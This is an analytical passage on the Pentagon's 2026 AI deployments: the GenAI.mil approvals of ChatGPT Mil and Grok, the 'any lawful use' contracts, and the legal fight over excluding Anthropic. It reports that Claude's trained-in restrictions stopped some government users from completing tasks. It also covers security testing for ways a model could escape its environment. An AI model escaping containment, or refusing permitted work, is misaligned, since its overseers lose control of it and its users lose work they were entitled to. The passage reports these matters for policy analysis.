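OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced the plan on February 9. ChatGPT Mil, the military version, launched 203 days later, on August 31. OpenAI had expected it sooner. Nextgov's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* (2026) reported that on June 16 Mohammed Husain, who leads some of OpenAI's cyber work, was looking forward to an announcement in early July.

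Grok took longer. The department signed its agreement with xAI on December 22, 2025, and was aiming for "early 2026," according to the Department of War's *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*, but the wait lasted 252 days. xAI became part of SpaceX during that time, and the product launched as "Starshield AI's Grok for Government." The merger may have complicated the review, since DISA looks at changes of ownership, but nobody has said so publicly.

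OpenAI's first Moderate authorization is a better comparison for these waits than the single day that civilian agencies waited for GPT-5.6, which was only a new model in a service that FedRAMP had already certified. ChatGPT Mil was a new service at a higher level, and officials had to assess a separate environment with its own accounts and files.

| Arrival | What was new | Counted from | Available | Wait |
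|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 in civilian agencies | A model in a certified service | Public release, July 9, 2026 | July 10, 2026 | 1 day |
| ChatGPT Enterprise at FedRAMP Moderate | A service | FedRAMP's priority list, September 2, 2025 | April 27, 2026 | 237 days |
| ChatGPT Mil at IL5 | A service | OpenAI's announcement, February 9, 2026 | August 31, 2026 | 203 days |
| Grok for Government at IL5 | A service | Agreement with xAI, December 22, 2025 | August 31, 2026 | 252 days |

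The FedRAMP Moderate authorization took longer than the approval of ChatGPT Mil, but the two would have taken about the same time without a government shutdown that added about six weeks. The comparison is rough, because the starting points are not quite equivalent and the companies may have done some of the work before the announcements. Still, the Defense Department does not seem to have been much slower than FedRAMP at approving a new OpenAI service, even though its approval covered more sensitive data.

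### The models on offer at launch

A person familiar with OpenAI's work told Vincent that ChatGPT Mil launched with version 5.4 and that GPT-5.6 Terra would follow "soon." GPT-5.5 was already OpenAI's most powerful model by April, so military users were getting a model that OpenAI had surpassed at least four months earlier. GPT-5.6 had been public for 53 days. The person described Terra as OpenAI's latest frontier model, but Sol is the most advanced model in the GPT-5.6 family, so military users would still not have OpenAI's best model after the upgrade.

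It is not clear why the department launched with the older version. Officials may have tested the service with 5.4, and replacing the model during the review would probably have meant repeating some tests. If so, the approval process held back the newer version without any official deciding to block it. Now that ChatGPT Mil is approved, a fairer measure of how the department handles new versions would be how soon the portal gets models that OpenAI released after August 31.

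Outsiders cannot tell how far the military's version of Grok trailed the public one. The Department of War did not name a version in its announcements of Grok or ChatGPT, and xAI and SpaceX did not respond to Vincent's request for comment. The IL5 approval of "Grok" therefore shows where it can run and what data it can handle, but not which model officials tested.

### What the security testing involved

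Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the testing, based on one unnamed former defense official who had helped test models for GenAI.mil. The official called the process "arduous." The department has to find the computing power, track users and their different security conditions, gather the data the model will draw on, and anticipate what people will ask it. DISA builds the environment. The National Security Agency (NSA), which helps defend military networks and spies on foreign ones, then looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out.

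That last part goes beyond the security reviews described in FedRAMP's rules, which do not test how a model behaves. Whether a model can escape depends on both the environment and the model's abilities and tendencies. The question became more pressing during the review, when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on July 21. No official has publicly connected that incident to the delay, and ChatGPT Mil had missed its early July date by then.

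The department has not published the results, so the public cannot tell whether the NSA found anything or how hard it looked. If the NSA found a way out of the environment, the obvious fix would have been to secure it better, which the government could do without asking OpenAI for a different model.

### What the companies changed

The clearest change was that OpenAI runs ChatGPT Mil in an authorized government cloud. A defense official told Nextgov that staff could not put controlled information into a commercial model, so ChatGPT Mil had to be "separate from the commercial model." Users' data stays in that cloud, and OpenAI does not use it to train its public or commercial models.

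The companies also seem to have left out some features. ChatGPT Mil started with chat, files, projects and custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up for a particular task, such as filling out travel forms. The Department of War promised more features "over time." The product has what OpenAI's source called "Offline Search," with citations and refreshable content, instead of live web search. The original plan for Grok included live information from X, Musk's social network, but the August announcement does not mention it. Reviewers could well have objected to a live feed because it would connect a sensitive system to an outside one, or the department may just have left the feature out of the press release.

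There is no public account of any staffing changes. OpenAI and xAI presumably had to show who could access the servers for these products and that none of those people were in China. Nothing suggests that reviewers also investigated the researchers who train the underlying models.

In February, OpenAI wrote that the models on GenAI.mil would have safeguards "supporting all lawful uses." This could mean that OpenAI trained the military version to refuse fewer requests, or only that it did not expect its normal safeguards to interfere with those uses. IL5 approval does not require a model to refuse less. OpenAI has a separate agreement with the department that limits domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and some high-stakes decisions, but NOTUS's *Pentagon Broadens AI Tools to Include ChatGPT and Grok* found it unclear whether those limits apply to ChatGPT Mil.

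NOTUS asked a Pentagon official whether the department might use the tools for targeting, intelligence analysis or decisions about force. The official replied that the tools were certified for controlled unclassified information at IL5, but did not address those uses. Officials from OpenAI and the department told Nextgov that they did not want to use the portal's models for combat. IL5 does not itself forbid combat use, although the ban on classified information rules out much combat work in practice.

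### Concerns about Grok

Most of the documented concerns about Grok involve its consumer version. In September 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to xAI's defense contract, worth up to $200 million, because of Grok's history of antisemitic answers and because xAI might get access to sensitive government data. SecureWorld (2026) lists several later legal problems. A British member of parliament filed a High Court claim alleging that Grok had generated sexual images of her without her consent, and French prosecutors opened a criminal investigation into whether controversies over Grok's deepfakes had been used to inflate xAI's valuation.

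The department has mostly defended adding Grok on other grounds, such as avoiding dependence on one supplier. That is a reason to have several models, but it does not address Warren's objections to Grok.

An IL5 review could do more about her objection over access to data than her objection over offensive or biased answers. DISA's guide has no test for such answers, so Grok could presumably pass even if it still gave them. Access to data is what the review is for. But OpenAI publicly promised to isolate military users' data and not to train its commercial models on it. The department's announcement of Grok contains no such promise from xAI, though the contract may well include one.

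No failure of the government version has become public. This is only mildly reassuring, because the department does not appear to have published error rates for any of the three tools. An expert quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set* warned that such systems "can be quite unreliable or fail" and that users might trust them too much. The warning applies equally to Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok.

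### How many people use the portal

By the department's count, more than 1 million people had used the portal at least once by February, 1.5 million by June and over 1.7 million by the end of August. James Mazol, a senior research official, estimated on September 22 that about 500,000 of them use AI nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). So The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* was probably wrong to describe the June figure as daily users.

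Two days after Mazol spoke, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a weekly figure larger than Mazol's total since the portal's launch. Either the two officials were counting different things or one of them was wrong.

The growth was less dramatic than it looks when officials compare these figures with the 80,000 people who they say used AI in the department before. The Air Force's earlier chatbot, NIPRGPT, had 80,000 users after its first three months in 2024 and 700,000 by the time it closed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. GenAI.mil still more than doubled the 700,000 figure.

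The portal's usefulness is harder to judge. The department told Congress in May that in six weeks nine Army writers had used it to produce a complete operations order for an exercise. A much larger staff would normally take six to nine months. This is the department's own example, and Military Times, which reported it, did not say how good the order was.

In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official said that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. GenAI.mil offered no API, did not work inside the official's email, and did not let the official build agents, which are AI programs that carry out a series of steps on a user's behalf.

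The complaint about agents is surprising because the department announced in April that staff had built 100,000 of them on the portal. The official probably meant agents that can work across email and other systems, which would be difficult without an API. The twelvefold difference is one person's estimate, and slow government computers may explain some of it. But the missing features are mostly connections to other systems, and civilian users of OpenAI's FedRAMP service were waiting for similar connections.

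### Whether the delay gave the department control

The department appears to have imposed most of the delay on itself. Its leaders wanted the tools and had announced them months before they were ready. The government was responsible for much of the work that the former official described, such as finding computing power and sorting out users' permissions. Computing power remains scarce. "We don't have the capacity," Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said in September, though he added that the whole industry had the same problem.

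The model itself does not seem to have been the main obstacle. OpenAI's models already had IL5 approval on AWS, apparently including GPT-5.4, which Nextgov reported in June was on AWS's government cloud. ChatGPT and Grok also arrived on the same day, which is suspicious because xAI had signed its agreement seven weeks before OpenAI's announcement. Both products may have been waiting for something on the government's side, or the department may have held one back to launch them together.

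The delay also created a security risk for the department. Staff whose approved tools are months behind the ones they use at home have more reason to use unauthorized ones, and DCSA warned in June that such "shadow AI" tools could leak data.

A self-imposed delay can still give officials some leverage, because a lab that is losing users to Google every month has good reason to agree to reviewers' requests. OpenAI did build a separate product with fewer outside connections. But the publicly known changes affected only the government's copy, and there is no sign that reviewers asked OpenAI or xAI to improve security in their research systems, screen their researchers or train their models differently.

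The addition of ChatGPT and Grok strengthened the department's position. When Gemini was the only model on the portal, withdrawing its approval would have left more than a million people without an AI tool there. The department can now remove any one of the three and tell staff to use the others. Emil Michael, who oversees the portal, said in September that relying on a single model had been a mistake. He was talking about Anthropic and the classified systems, but the same reasoning applies to GenAI.mil.

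## The 2026 agreements for Secret and Top Secret networks

GenAI.mil handles data only up to IL5. At the start of 2026, Claude was the only model from the department's four main AI suppliers that it used in classified work, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*. By May 1 the department had announced agreements with eight companies other than Anthropic for its Secret and Top Secret networks. OpenAI negotiated some safeguards, but the department said every company agreed to let the military use its technology for any lawful purpose. Hegseth had told his officials in January to insist on this term.

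### Hegseth's January memorandum

In his AI strategy memorandum of January 9, Hegseth gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language (the all-lawful-uses term) into any contract for AI services, including contracts for unclassified work (Department of War, 2026). His reason was that the department needs models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications."

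The term does not oblige a lab to retrain a model that refuses lawful requests. In the same paragraph, Hegseth came closer to regulating training by ruling out models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with truthful answers. He wanted benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days, as a main criterion for choosing what to buy. A lab could ignore those benchmarks but might lose sales.

He also required the department's chief digital and AI office to arrange with suppliers to deploy the newest models "within 30 days of public release," which also became a main criterion for future purchases. The deadline puts pressure on both the labs and the department's own officials, who have to test each version before they install it on an isolated network. The department missed the target even on its unclassified portal, where ChatGPT Mil launched without GPT-5.6, a model that had been public for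 53 days.

Hegseth treated security approvals mainly as a source of delay. He listed authorizations to operate, testing and certification among the "blockers" that officials had to eliminate, and set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive "non-statutory requirements." In a speech that month he called such barriers "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences," according to Air University.

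The memorandum does not list what the board may waive. DISA's security guide is department policy, so the board could presumably waive parts of it. FedRAMP has a basis in statute. Personnel clearances rest on an executive order rather than a statute, but a Pentagon board probably cannot set aside a president's order. There is no public example of the board waiving an approval for a frontier lab. Even so, an official who wanted to hold up a model until the lab improved its security would now have to explain the delay to people responsible for removing such obstacles.

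### OpenAI's agreement

The classified agreements built on prototype contracts that the department had signed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in July 2025. OpenAI's classified agreement is a February 27, 2026, amendment to its contract, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The Intercept sued to get more than 400 pages of contract papers, but the government blacked out much of them. Most of what is known about the terms therefore comes from OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which quotes some of the clauses. OpenAI wrote it to defend the deal, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called "definitely rushed."

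The department can use OpenAI's models only through a cloud service, not on "edge devices" such as a computer aboard a drone. OpenAI argues that this rules out fully autonomous weapons, because they would need the model on board. This is a good argument about weapons that have to work without a connection. But a cloud service can also run automated decision-making, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026) pointed out, so the argument is weaker for weapons that stay connected.

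**OpenAI's safety system.** OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over what it calls its safety stack, the technical and human checks between the model and its users. These include classifiers, programs that recognize certain kinds of request or answer. OpenAI says it will run and update the classifiers itself, which will let it verify independently that the department respects its limits. According to Fortune's *OpenAI is negotiating with the U.S. government, Sam Altman tells staff*, Altman told staff that the government would not force OpenAI to make the model do a task it had refused. Anthropic has nothing comparable on classified networks. But OpenAI has not explained who will review what its classifiers find, or what those reviewers may do about it.

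OpenAI engineers with clearances help the military use the models, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop." The contract allows the department to send the engineers to "warfighting support settings," including the combatant commands that run military operations. OpenAI presents these people as a safeguard because they might notice misuse. But the department they are supposed to watch is also their customer, and it controls their clearances. An engineer who saw something troubling could not describe it to uncleared colleagues.

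**Limits on use.** The department may use the system "for all lawful purposes." The system will not independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control." This limit adds little to the first term, because it forbids only what other rules already forbid, and the department writes some of those rules. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood at signing, so a later change would not loosen it. The clauses it published give a date for the department's directive on autonomous weapons, but none of them excludes later changes to law and policy in general. *All Lawful Use*, a critical post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued that contract law does not usually work the way OpenAI described.

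**The March 2 amendment.** OpenAI and the department added surveillance terms within days (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*). The department may not "intentionally" use the system to spy on Americans at home, including through personal data the government buys. On this point the contract seems stricter than the law. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, had just told Fortune (2026) that agencies may lawfully buy bulk data on Americans and have AI analyze it.

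The amendment's weak point is the word "intentionally." A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI called it "the get out of jail free card" in an interview with The Intercept (2026). An agency could say that it was studying foreigners and that Americans appeared in its data only incidentally.

OpenAI also says the department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. The clauses OpenAI published do not include this restriction. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept that he did not believe the contract contained it, because it would keep the tools away from urgent intelligence work. Carson runs a political group that Anthropic partly funds.

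#### Updates and suspension

OpenAI has published no clause on model updates. Fortune reported from the staff meeting that OpenAI would control "which models are deployed and where," so the department probably cannot make it supply a particular version. It is less clear whether the department can refuse a new version, but it probably can, because DISA can revoke an authorization over a risky change that DISA did not approve. If so, a new model can be deployed only if OpenAI offers it and the department consents.

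The classifiers may be easier to change. If OpenAI can update them as freely as it suggests, it could alter what military users get from the system without replacing the model. Michael expressed a similar fear about Anthropic in the memo he wrote three days after OpenAI signed. Anthropic could not change Claude's behavior during an operation, but OpenAI, by its own account, had just negotiated something like the right to do so with its own system. The department may have trusted OpenAI more, or attached unpublished conditions. The February 27 contract has a "System Oversight" section that might explain the difference, but the government redacted all of it.

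OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the department broke the terms, but it does not claim a right to suspend service during a dispute. Its control of the safety system could let it block some requests, and Bloomberg noted that cloud systems are easier to cut off than systems at the edge. The department can stop using the service at any time. Altman did not claim any veto over operations and told staff that those decisions belonged to officials such as Hegseth, according to Tom's Guide's *Leaked transcript*.

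#### The clause on "minimal refusal rates"

One of the released papers contains the clearest public evidence that officials tried to change how a lab's model behaves. It describes "OpenAI Mission Models" that OpenAI would design for national security, with "minimal refusal rates," according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). The paper is a version of an amendment that OpenAI signed on February 6, three weeks before the classified agreement.

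OpenAI says the department proposed this wording and dropped it when OpenAI objected. The government's lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and said days afterward that it was not the final version. The department now says the phrase is in none of its active contracts with OpenAI. This is probably true, since both parties have said so on the record and the correct document could come out in the lawsuit. But the February 27 contract has a section with the same heading on "Mission Models," and the government redacted all of its text.

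If OpenAI's account is right, a lab that the department badly wanted could refuse a request about its model and still get the contract.

Under the 2025 contracts, all four companies also agreed to brief the department on how their frontier models perform and where the technology is going, and to forecast the risks of models they have not yet released. This information is useful to officials, but the arrangement is much weaker than an inspection because the labs decide what to put in the briefings. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that relying on companies to report their own products' risks is a conflict of interest.

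### Google's terms

Google amended its contract on April 27 to put Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose," according to Tom's Hardware. The contract is not public, and the known details come from a report by The Information, a technology news site. The main difference from OpenAI's deal is that Google must help adjust its "AI safety settings and filters at the government's request," as 9to5Google quotes it, while OpenAI kept that decision for itself. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) also drew this contrast.

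No accreditation rule gives officials this much say over a model's behavior. The scope of the duty depends on what counts as a "setting." The duty clearly covers separate filters but might not cover refusals that Google trained into the model's weights, and the reported wording does not mention retraining.

Google's stated limits are weak. According to PYMNTS, the two sides agree that the system is "not intended" and "should not be used" for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons that lack appropriate human oversight. Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions. Fortune (2026) reported that Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, criticized both the missing veto and the duty to modify filters.

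### What the department announced on May 1

The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* named eight companies that would deploy their technology at IL6 and IL7 "for lawful operational use." The department had already confirmed deals with OpenAI, Google and xAI.

| Company | Expected contribution | Publicly known terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT models | All lawful purposes; cloud only; OpenAI runs the safety system; some limits on surveillance and weapons |
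| Google | Gemini models | Any lawful government purpose; must help adjust filters; no veto |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Grok models | Any lawful use; no contract text for classified work |
| Nvidia | Its own models, many with open weights | Any lawful use |
| Reflection | Models it had not yet released | Any lawful use |
| Microsoft, Amazon Web Services | Mainly cloud infrastructure | Any lawful use |
| Oracle | AI services and cloud | "Lawful use," in Oracle (2026) |

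The agreements were with companies, and the department did not name a model version or cloud service. An agreement to deploy a system is also not an authorization to operate it. Breaking Defense described the companies' AI as approved for the networks, but DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight had been authorized or some were still in the process. The department did not answer DefenseScoop's questions.

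A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies were on contract while others were "still finalizing the details," without naming them. The unfinished contracts were presumably with some of the five newcomers. Oracle joined only hours after the first announcement. The department did not disclose any payments or say when the models would be available.

Reflection, a startup backed by Nvidia, is the best evidence that nobody had approved a model, because it had not released one to the public. eWeek's *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push* suggested that the department might get private test versions. In a letter to Hegseth on July 6, Warren (2026) asked what criteria Reflection had met. She also asked for the full text of every agreement and whether the terms were identical, because the department had given Congress almost no details.

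Models from at least two of the labs reached working systems. Michael told Vincent that by September, military users of Maven, Palantir's software for intelligence and targeting, had tried newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok faster. He said about 90% of the classified work that had relied on Anthropic had moved to other suppliers. He had reason to describe the change favorably and gave no test results.

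### Who holds the weights

The agreements combine three ways of supplying a model, and the government's position is quite different in each. The first column below is based on OpenAI's description of its own deal.

| | Service the lab runs | Model in another company's cloud | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | OpenAI's February agreement | Claude Gov on partners' platforms | Nvidia; Reflection, if it publishes its weights |
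| Who holds the working copy | The lab, or a cloud company acting for it | The cloud company or a contractor | The department, or anyone it chooses |
| Who can change the model | The lab, probably with the department's consent | The lab offers a new version; the department decides whether to install it | The department |
| Can the lab see misuse? | Possibly, through its classifiers and cleared staff | No, in Claude's case | No |
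| Can the lab stop the model? | Probably | No, in Claude's case | No |

The first two arrangements are hard to distinguish because OpenAI has not said whose data centers it uses for classified work. If Microsoft or AWS operates them, OpenAI's control depends on what that company allows, and much of the accreditation would concern the cloud company's systems.

Open weights give the department the most control over a model. The department can keep one version indefinitely, train out refusals without asking anyone, and study the weights directly, and the supplier cannot enforce a usage policy by withdrawing access. But open weights also give officials the least reason to investigate the lab, because the lab has already published the weights it would otherwise have to guard, and the department does not need the lab's staff to operate the model. The remaining security question is whether anyone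 tampered with the weights before the department got them.

A government that wanted to control only its own models might therefore use open-weight models for everything. The main drawback is that open-weight models have usually been worse than the best closed ones. Hegseth's demand for the newest models pushes the department back toward labs that don't release their weights.

### Whether the department used access to obtain the terms

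Critics of the agreements say the department used access to its classified networks to pressure labs into terms they would otherwise have rejected. The public record mostly supports this, although the pressure came through contracts, and there is no sign that anyone misused a security review.

In February, an official admitted that the dispute with Anthropic had helped the department set the tone for its talks with OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). All three later accepted the all-lawful-uses term, while Anthropic refused it and lost its place. Warren cited a New York Times report that officials hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to drop its objections.

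Some labs may have needed little pressure. A senior official told Axios in February that one of the three had already accepted the term. OpenAI obtained a safety system under its own control and a stricter surveillance clause after signing. So the department would negotiate how a lab protected its limits, as long as the lab conceded the general principle.

There is no evidence that DISA or DCSA withheld an approval until a lab signed. DCSA cleared Anthropic despite the company's bans on two military uses, which counts against the idea.

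But the contract and the accreditation are hard to separate in practice. A supplier needs a sponsor both for an authorization at IL4 or above and for a facility clearance. Since January, any part of the department that buys AI services has had orders to include the all-lawful-uses term. A lab that rejects the term will struggle to find a customer there to sponsor it, and without one it will probably never reach a security review, whether or not the review would consider its usage policy.

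### The department's reasons and the critics' reading

Michael's main argument for the agreements was that they diversified the department's suppliers. He said on May 1 that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner" and that the department now had closed models, open models and several clouds. In September he added that the leading lab can change every month or even every week, so a military that depends on one supplier could end up with a model that has fallen behind. That concern is unrelated to Anthropic's politics. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon policy adviser now at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, told DefenseScoop that the move was "long overdue." She thought users who could compare several models would also learn sooner where each one fails.

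This is a strong case for having several suppliers, but it does not explain why they all need to accept the same term. Hegseth defended that requirement on grounds of authority, writing after Anthropic refused that the military would "never be held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech." Some critics of the agreements share part of this concern. Khlaaf, for instance, called it worrying that private companies get to make decisions in warfare that are a state's responsibility.

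OpenAI set limits on military use in its deal, so The Next Web somewhat oversimplified when it read the May announcement as a warning that the department would replace any AI company that set such limits. Warren raised a stronger objection, arguing that a standard of lawful use could allow serious abuses because the department already buys large amounts of data about Americans and no law prohibits lethal autonomous weapons. As far as outsiders can tell, most of these agreements give a lab no contractual right to stop such uses.

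## The exclusion of Anthropic after it had been cleared

Anthropic refused the all-lawful-uses term on February 26, 2026. Within a week, Hegseth had barred the company from defense work, although it held a Top Secret facility clearance and an authorization for Claude at FedRAMP High. He used two procurement statutes that let him exclude a supplier whatever approvals it holds, so he did not need DCSA or FedRAMP to withdraw theirs. A federal judge in California has since ruled against his use of one statute, and an appeals court in Washington has upheld his use of the other.

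### The talks over two limits

The dispute grew out of the plan to put Claude on GenAI.mil. In fall 2025, the department told Anthropic it would have to drop all its usage restrictions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. From December 4, Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language about the two bans.

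Amodei objected to autonomous weapons because he thought Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake might do. He similarly worried that Claude, if used for surveillance, might collect more about Americans than its user intended. But he also argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, which in effect means that the law allows too much. The department could reasonably answer that Congress should decide this, not a supplier. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another company if it did not want Anthropic's terms.

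The emails stayed polite while both sides made their case in public. On February 24, Amodei and Hegseth met. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable," but said that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk. (He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.)

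Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, was at the meeting. By her account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth said nothing about Claude being unsafe or open to tampering. He threatened the designation as a penalty for not signing, and nobody in the department had yet documented a security risk. The first document to address one, a report from an outside vendor, dates from two days later. Judge Rita Lin found no evidence in it of the risks the department later claimed.

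### One week from refusal to removal

At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, February 27, about an hour before Hegseth's deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Defense Department and similar agencies six months to do so. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic." Read literally, that ban would have stopped Amazon, which sells cloud services to the military, from hosting Claude for anyone.

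Michael finished his risk memo on Monday, March 2, one business day after the posts. Hegseth signed the formal determinations on Tuesday, and Anthropic received notice on Wednesday. That Wednesday morning, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Michael had called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat" in his memo, and it is hard to see why he would still have wanted a deal if he believed that.

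On March 5, the department's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days. (Bot Mutiny dates the order to March 6.) The order also covered the lists and marketplaces through which the department buys technology and extended the ban to all contracts with defense companies.

Civilian agencies moved faster. GSA suspended Claude on USAi, its AI platform for other agencies, on the day of Trump's post. The National Nuclear Security Administration sent Anthropic stop-work orders. On February 28, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission denied a request to authorize a Claude model because its use was "strictly prohibited." The president seems to have already made the security decision for the commission's officials.

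### What the two statutes allow

Congress passed the older statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010 because it worried that a globalized technology industry had left military systems open to attack through suppliers' parts and software. The newer one, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The table follows Lin's order for § 3252 and the D.C. Circuit's opinion for § 4713.

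| | § 3252 | § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The defense secretary | The head of an agency |
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What counts as a risk | That the adversary may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | That the person may sabotage an information-technology product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
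| Required finding | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Other steps | Consult procurement officials; explain the decision to congressional committees | Give the supplier notice and a chance to respond, though an urgent national security interest can delay this |
| Reach | National security systems, and technology bought for them | The agency's contracts with the supplier, and subcontracts that use the supplier for the agency's work |
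| Where to challenge it | A federal trial court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

Neither statute allowed Hegseth to stop defense contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. The government conceded in California that this part of his post had no legal basis, but he never withdrew it.

The difference in wording may explain part of the split between the courts. It is harder to call an American company that openly argues over a contract an "adversary" bent on subversion than to say it could "manipulate" how its product works, since every lab decides what its models will refuse to do. The second claim then depends largely on whether manipulation requires bad intent. Congress put the word "maliciously" next to unwanted functions but did not repeat it before "manipulate."

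### Where the two courts disagree

Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9. Lin issued a preliminary injunction on March 26 and ruled mostly for Anthropic on August 27. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the government.

| | Judge Lin, August 27 | D.C. Circuit majority, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Trump's and Hegseth's directives; the § 3252 designation | The § 4713 exclusion |
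| Was Anthropic a risk that the statute covers? | No. The statute is about covert acts, not open bargaining | Yes. Claude's built-in restrictions, and doubt about its use in operations, were enough |
| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Did Anthropic get fair notice? | No | Yes |
| Result | Directives and designation unlawful | Exclusion stands |

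The appeals judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, relied on three facts about Claude. Anthropic trains restrictions into the model, and those restrictions had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks. The department was also unsure that Claude would work when needed, because of a dispute over whether the contractual bans covered an ongoing military operation.

Lin gave the dispute over the operation much less weight, because Michael had not named anything Anthropic did to stop Claude's use. Once the government dropped the claim that Anthropic could reach deployed models, its case depended on whether it trusted the company. Lin did not think a supplier becomes a potential adversary by asking questions or being stubborn about contract terms.

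The majority's reasoning is hard to limit to Anthropic. All the main frontier labs train their models to refuse some requests, so a rule based on built-in restrictions would let an agency head exclude any of them. Only the doubt about operations sets Anthropic apart, and it rests on one executive's questions to a contractor. That doubt could be a sensible reason for a military to choose another supplier, but it is weak grounds for a formal finding that Anthropic threatens national security.

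The department could have just stopped buying Claude, with Anthropic's help. It told Lin that this would not have addressed Anthropic's role as a subcontractor, a fair point, since the military got Claude mostly through other companies. Lin replied that Michael had not mentioned this problem in his memo and that ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontracts with barred companies. But the rule she cited exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, which may include much of what Anthropic sells.

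#### Retaliation or a contract dispute

Lin relied mainly on the government's own words in finding retaliation. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling." In his memo, Michael wrote that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press." The government argued that it would have reached the same decision if Anthropic had refused quietly.

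She rejected this partly because the department had cleared the company and praised its product during the two years the two bans had been in place. That argument is weakened by the department's decision in January to change what it wanted from all its suppliers. Her better argument was based on the government lawyers' stated fear that Anthropic would secretly alter a future model whatever its contract said. If that was the danger, Anthropic could not have removed it by signing, so its refusal to sign does not explain the designation.

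The D.C. Circuit held that the department had acted because of the refusal, not because Anthropic supports more regulation of AI. It reviewed only the § 4713 exclusion. Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's attempt to cut the company off from every defense contractor went far beyond any plausible security need, and they were some of Lin's best evidence of punishment. But both courts had Michael's memo, and they reached incompatible conclusions about why he wrote it.

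#### Notice and procedure

The statutes may also partly explain why the courts disagreed about notice. The majority found that the department had promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and its reasons, and had then let the company contest it. Anthropic asked the department to reconsider and received an answer on June 4, three months after the exclusion took effect. Lin thought the company should have been heard before it was excluded, because nothing was urgent. Anthropic pointed out to the appeals court that the department was demanding six more months of service while treating the exclusion as urgent.

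Lin found other procedural faults in the § 3252 designation. Hegseth sent identical letters to six congressional committees without discussing less intrusive measures, which the statute requires. The department's regulations called for the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael did it instead. That under secretary also oversees DCSA, so the department bypassed the office best placed to know what DCSA had learned in vetting Anthropic. As far as the court record shows, nobody consulted DCSA.

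### Judge Henderson's dissent

At the hearing on May 19, the third appeals judge, Karen Henderson, had called the department's action "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*). She also said, "For the life of me, I don't see any evidence of maliciousness," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

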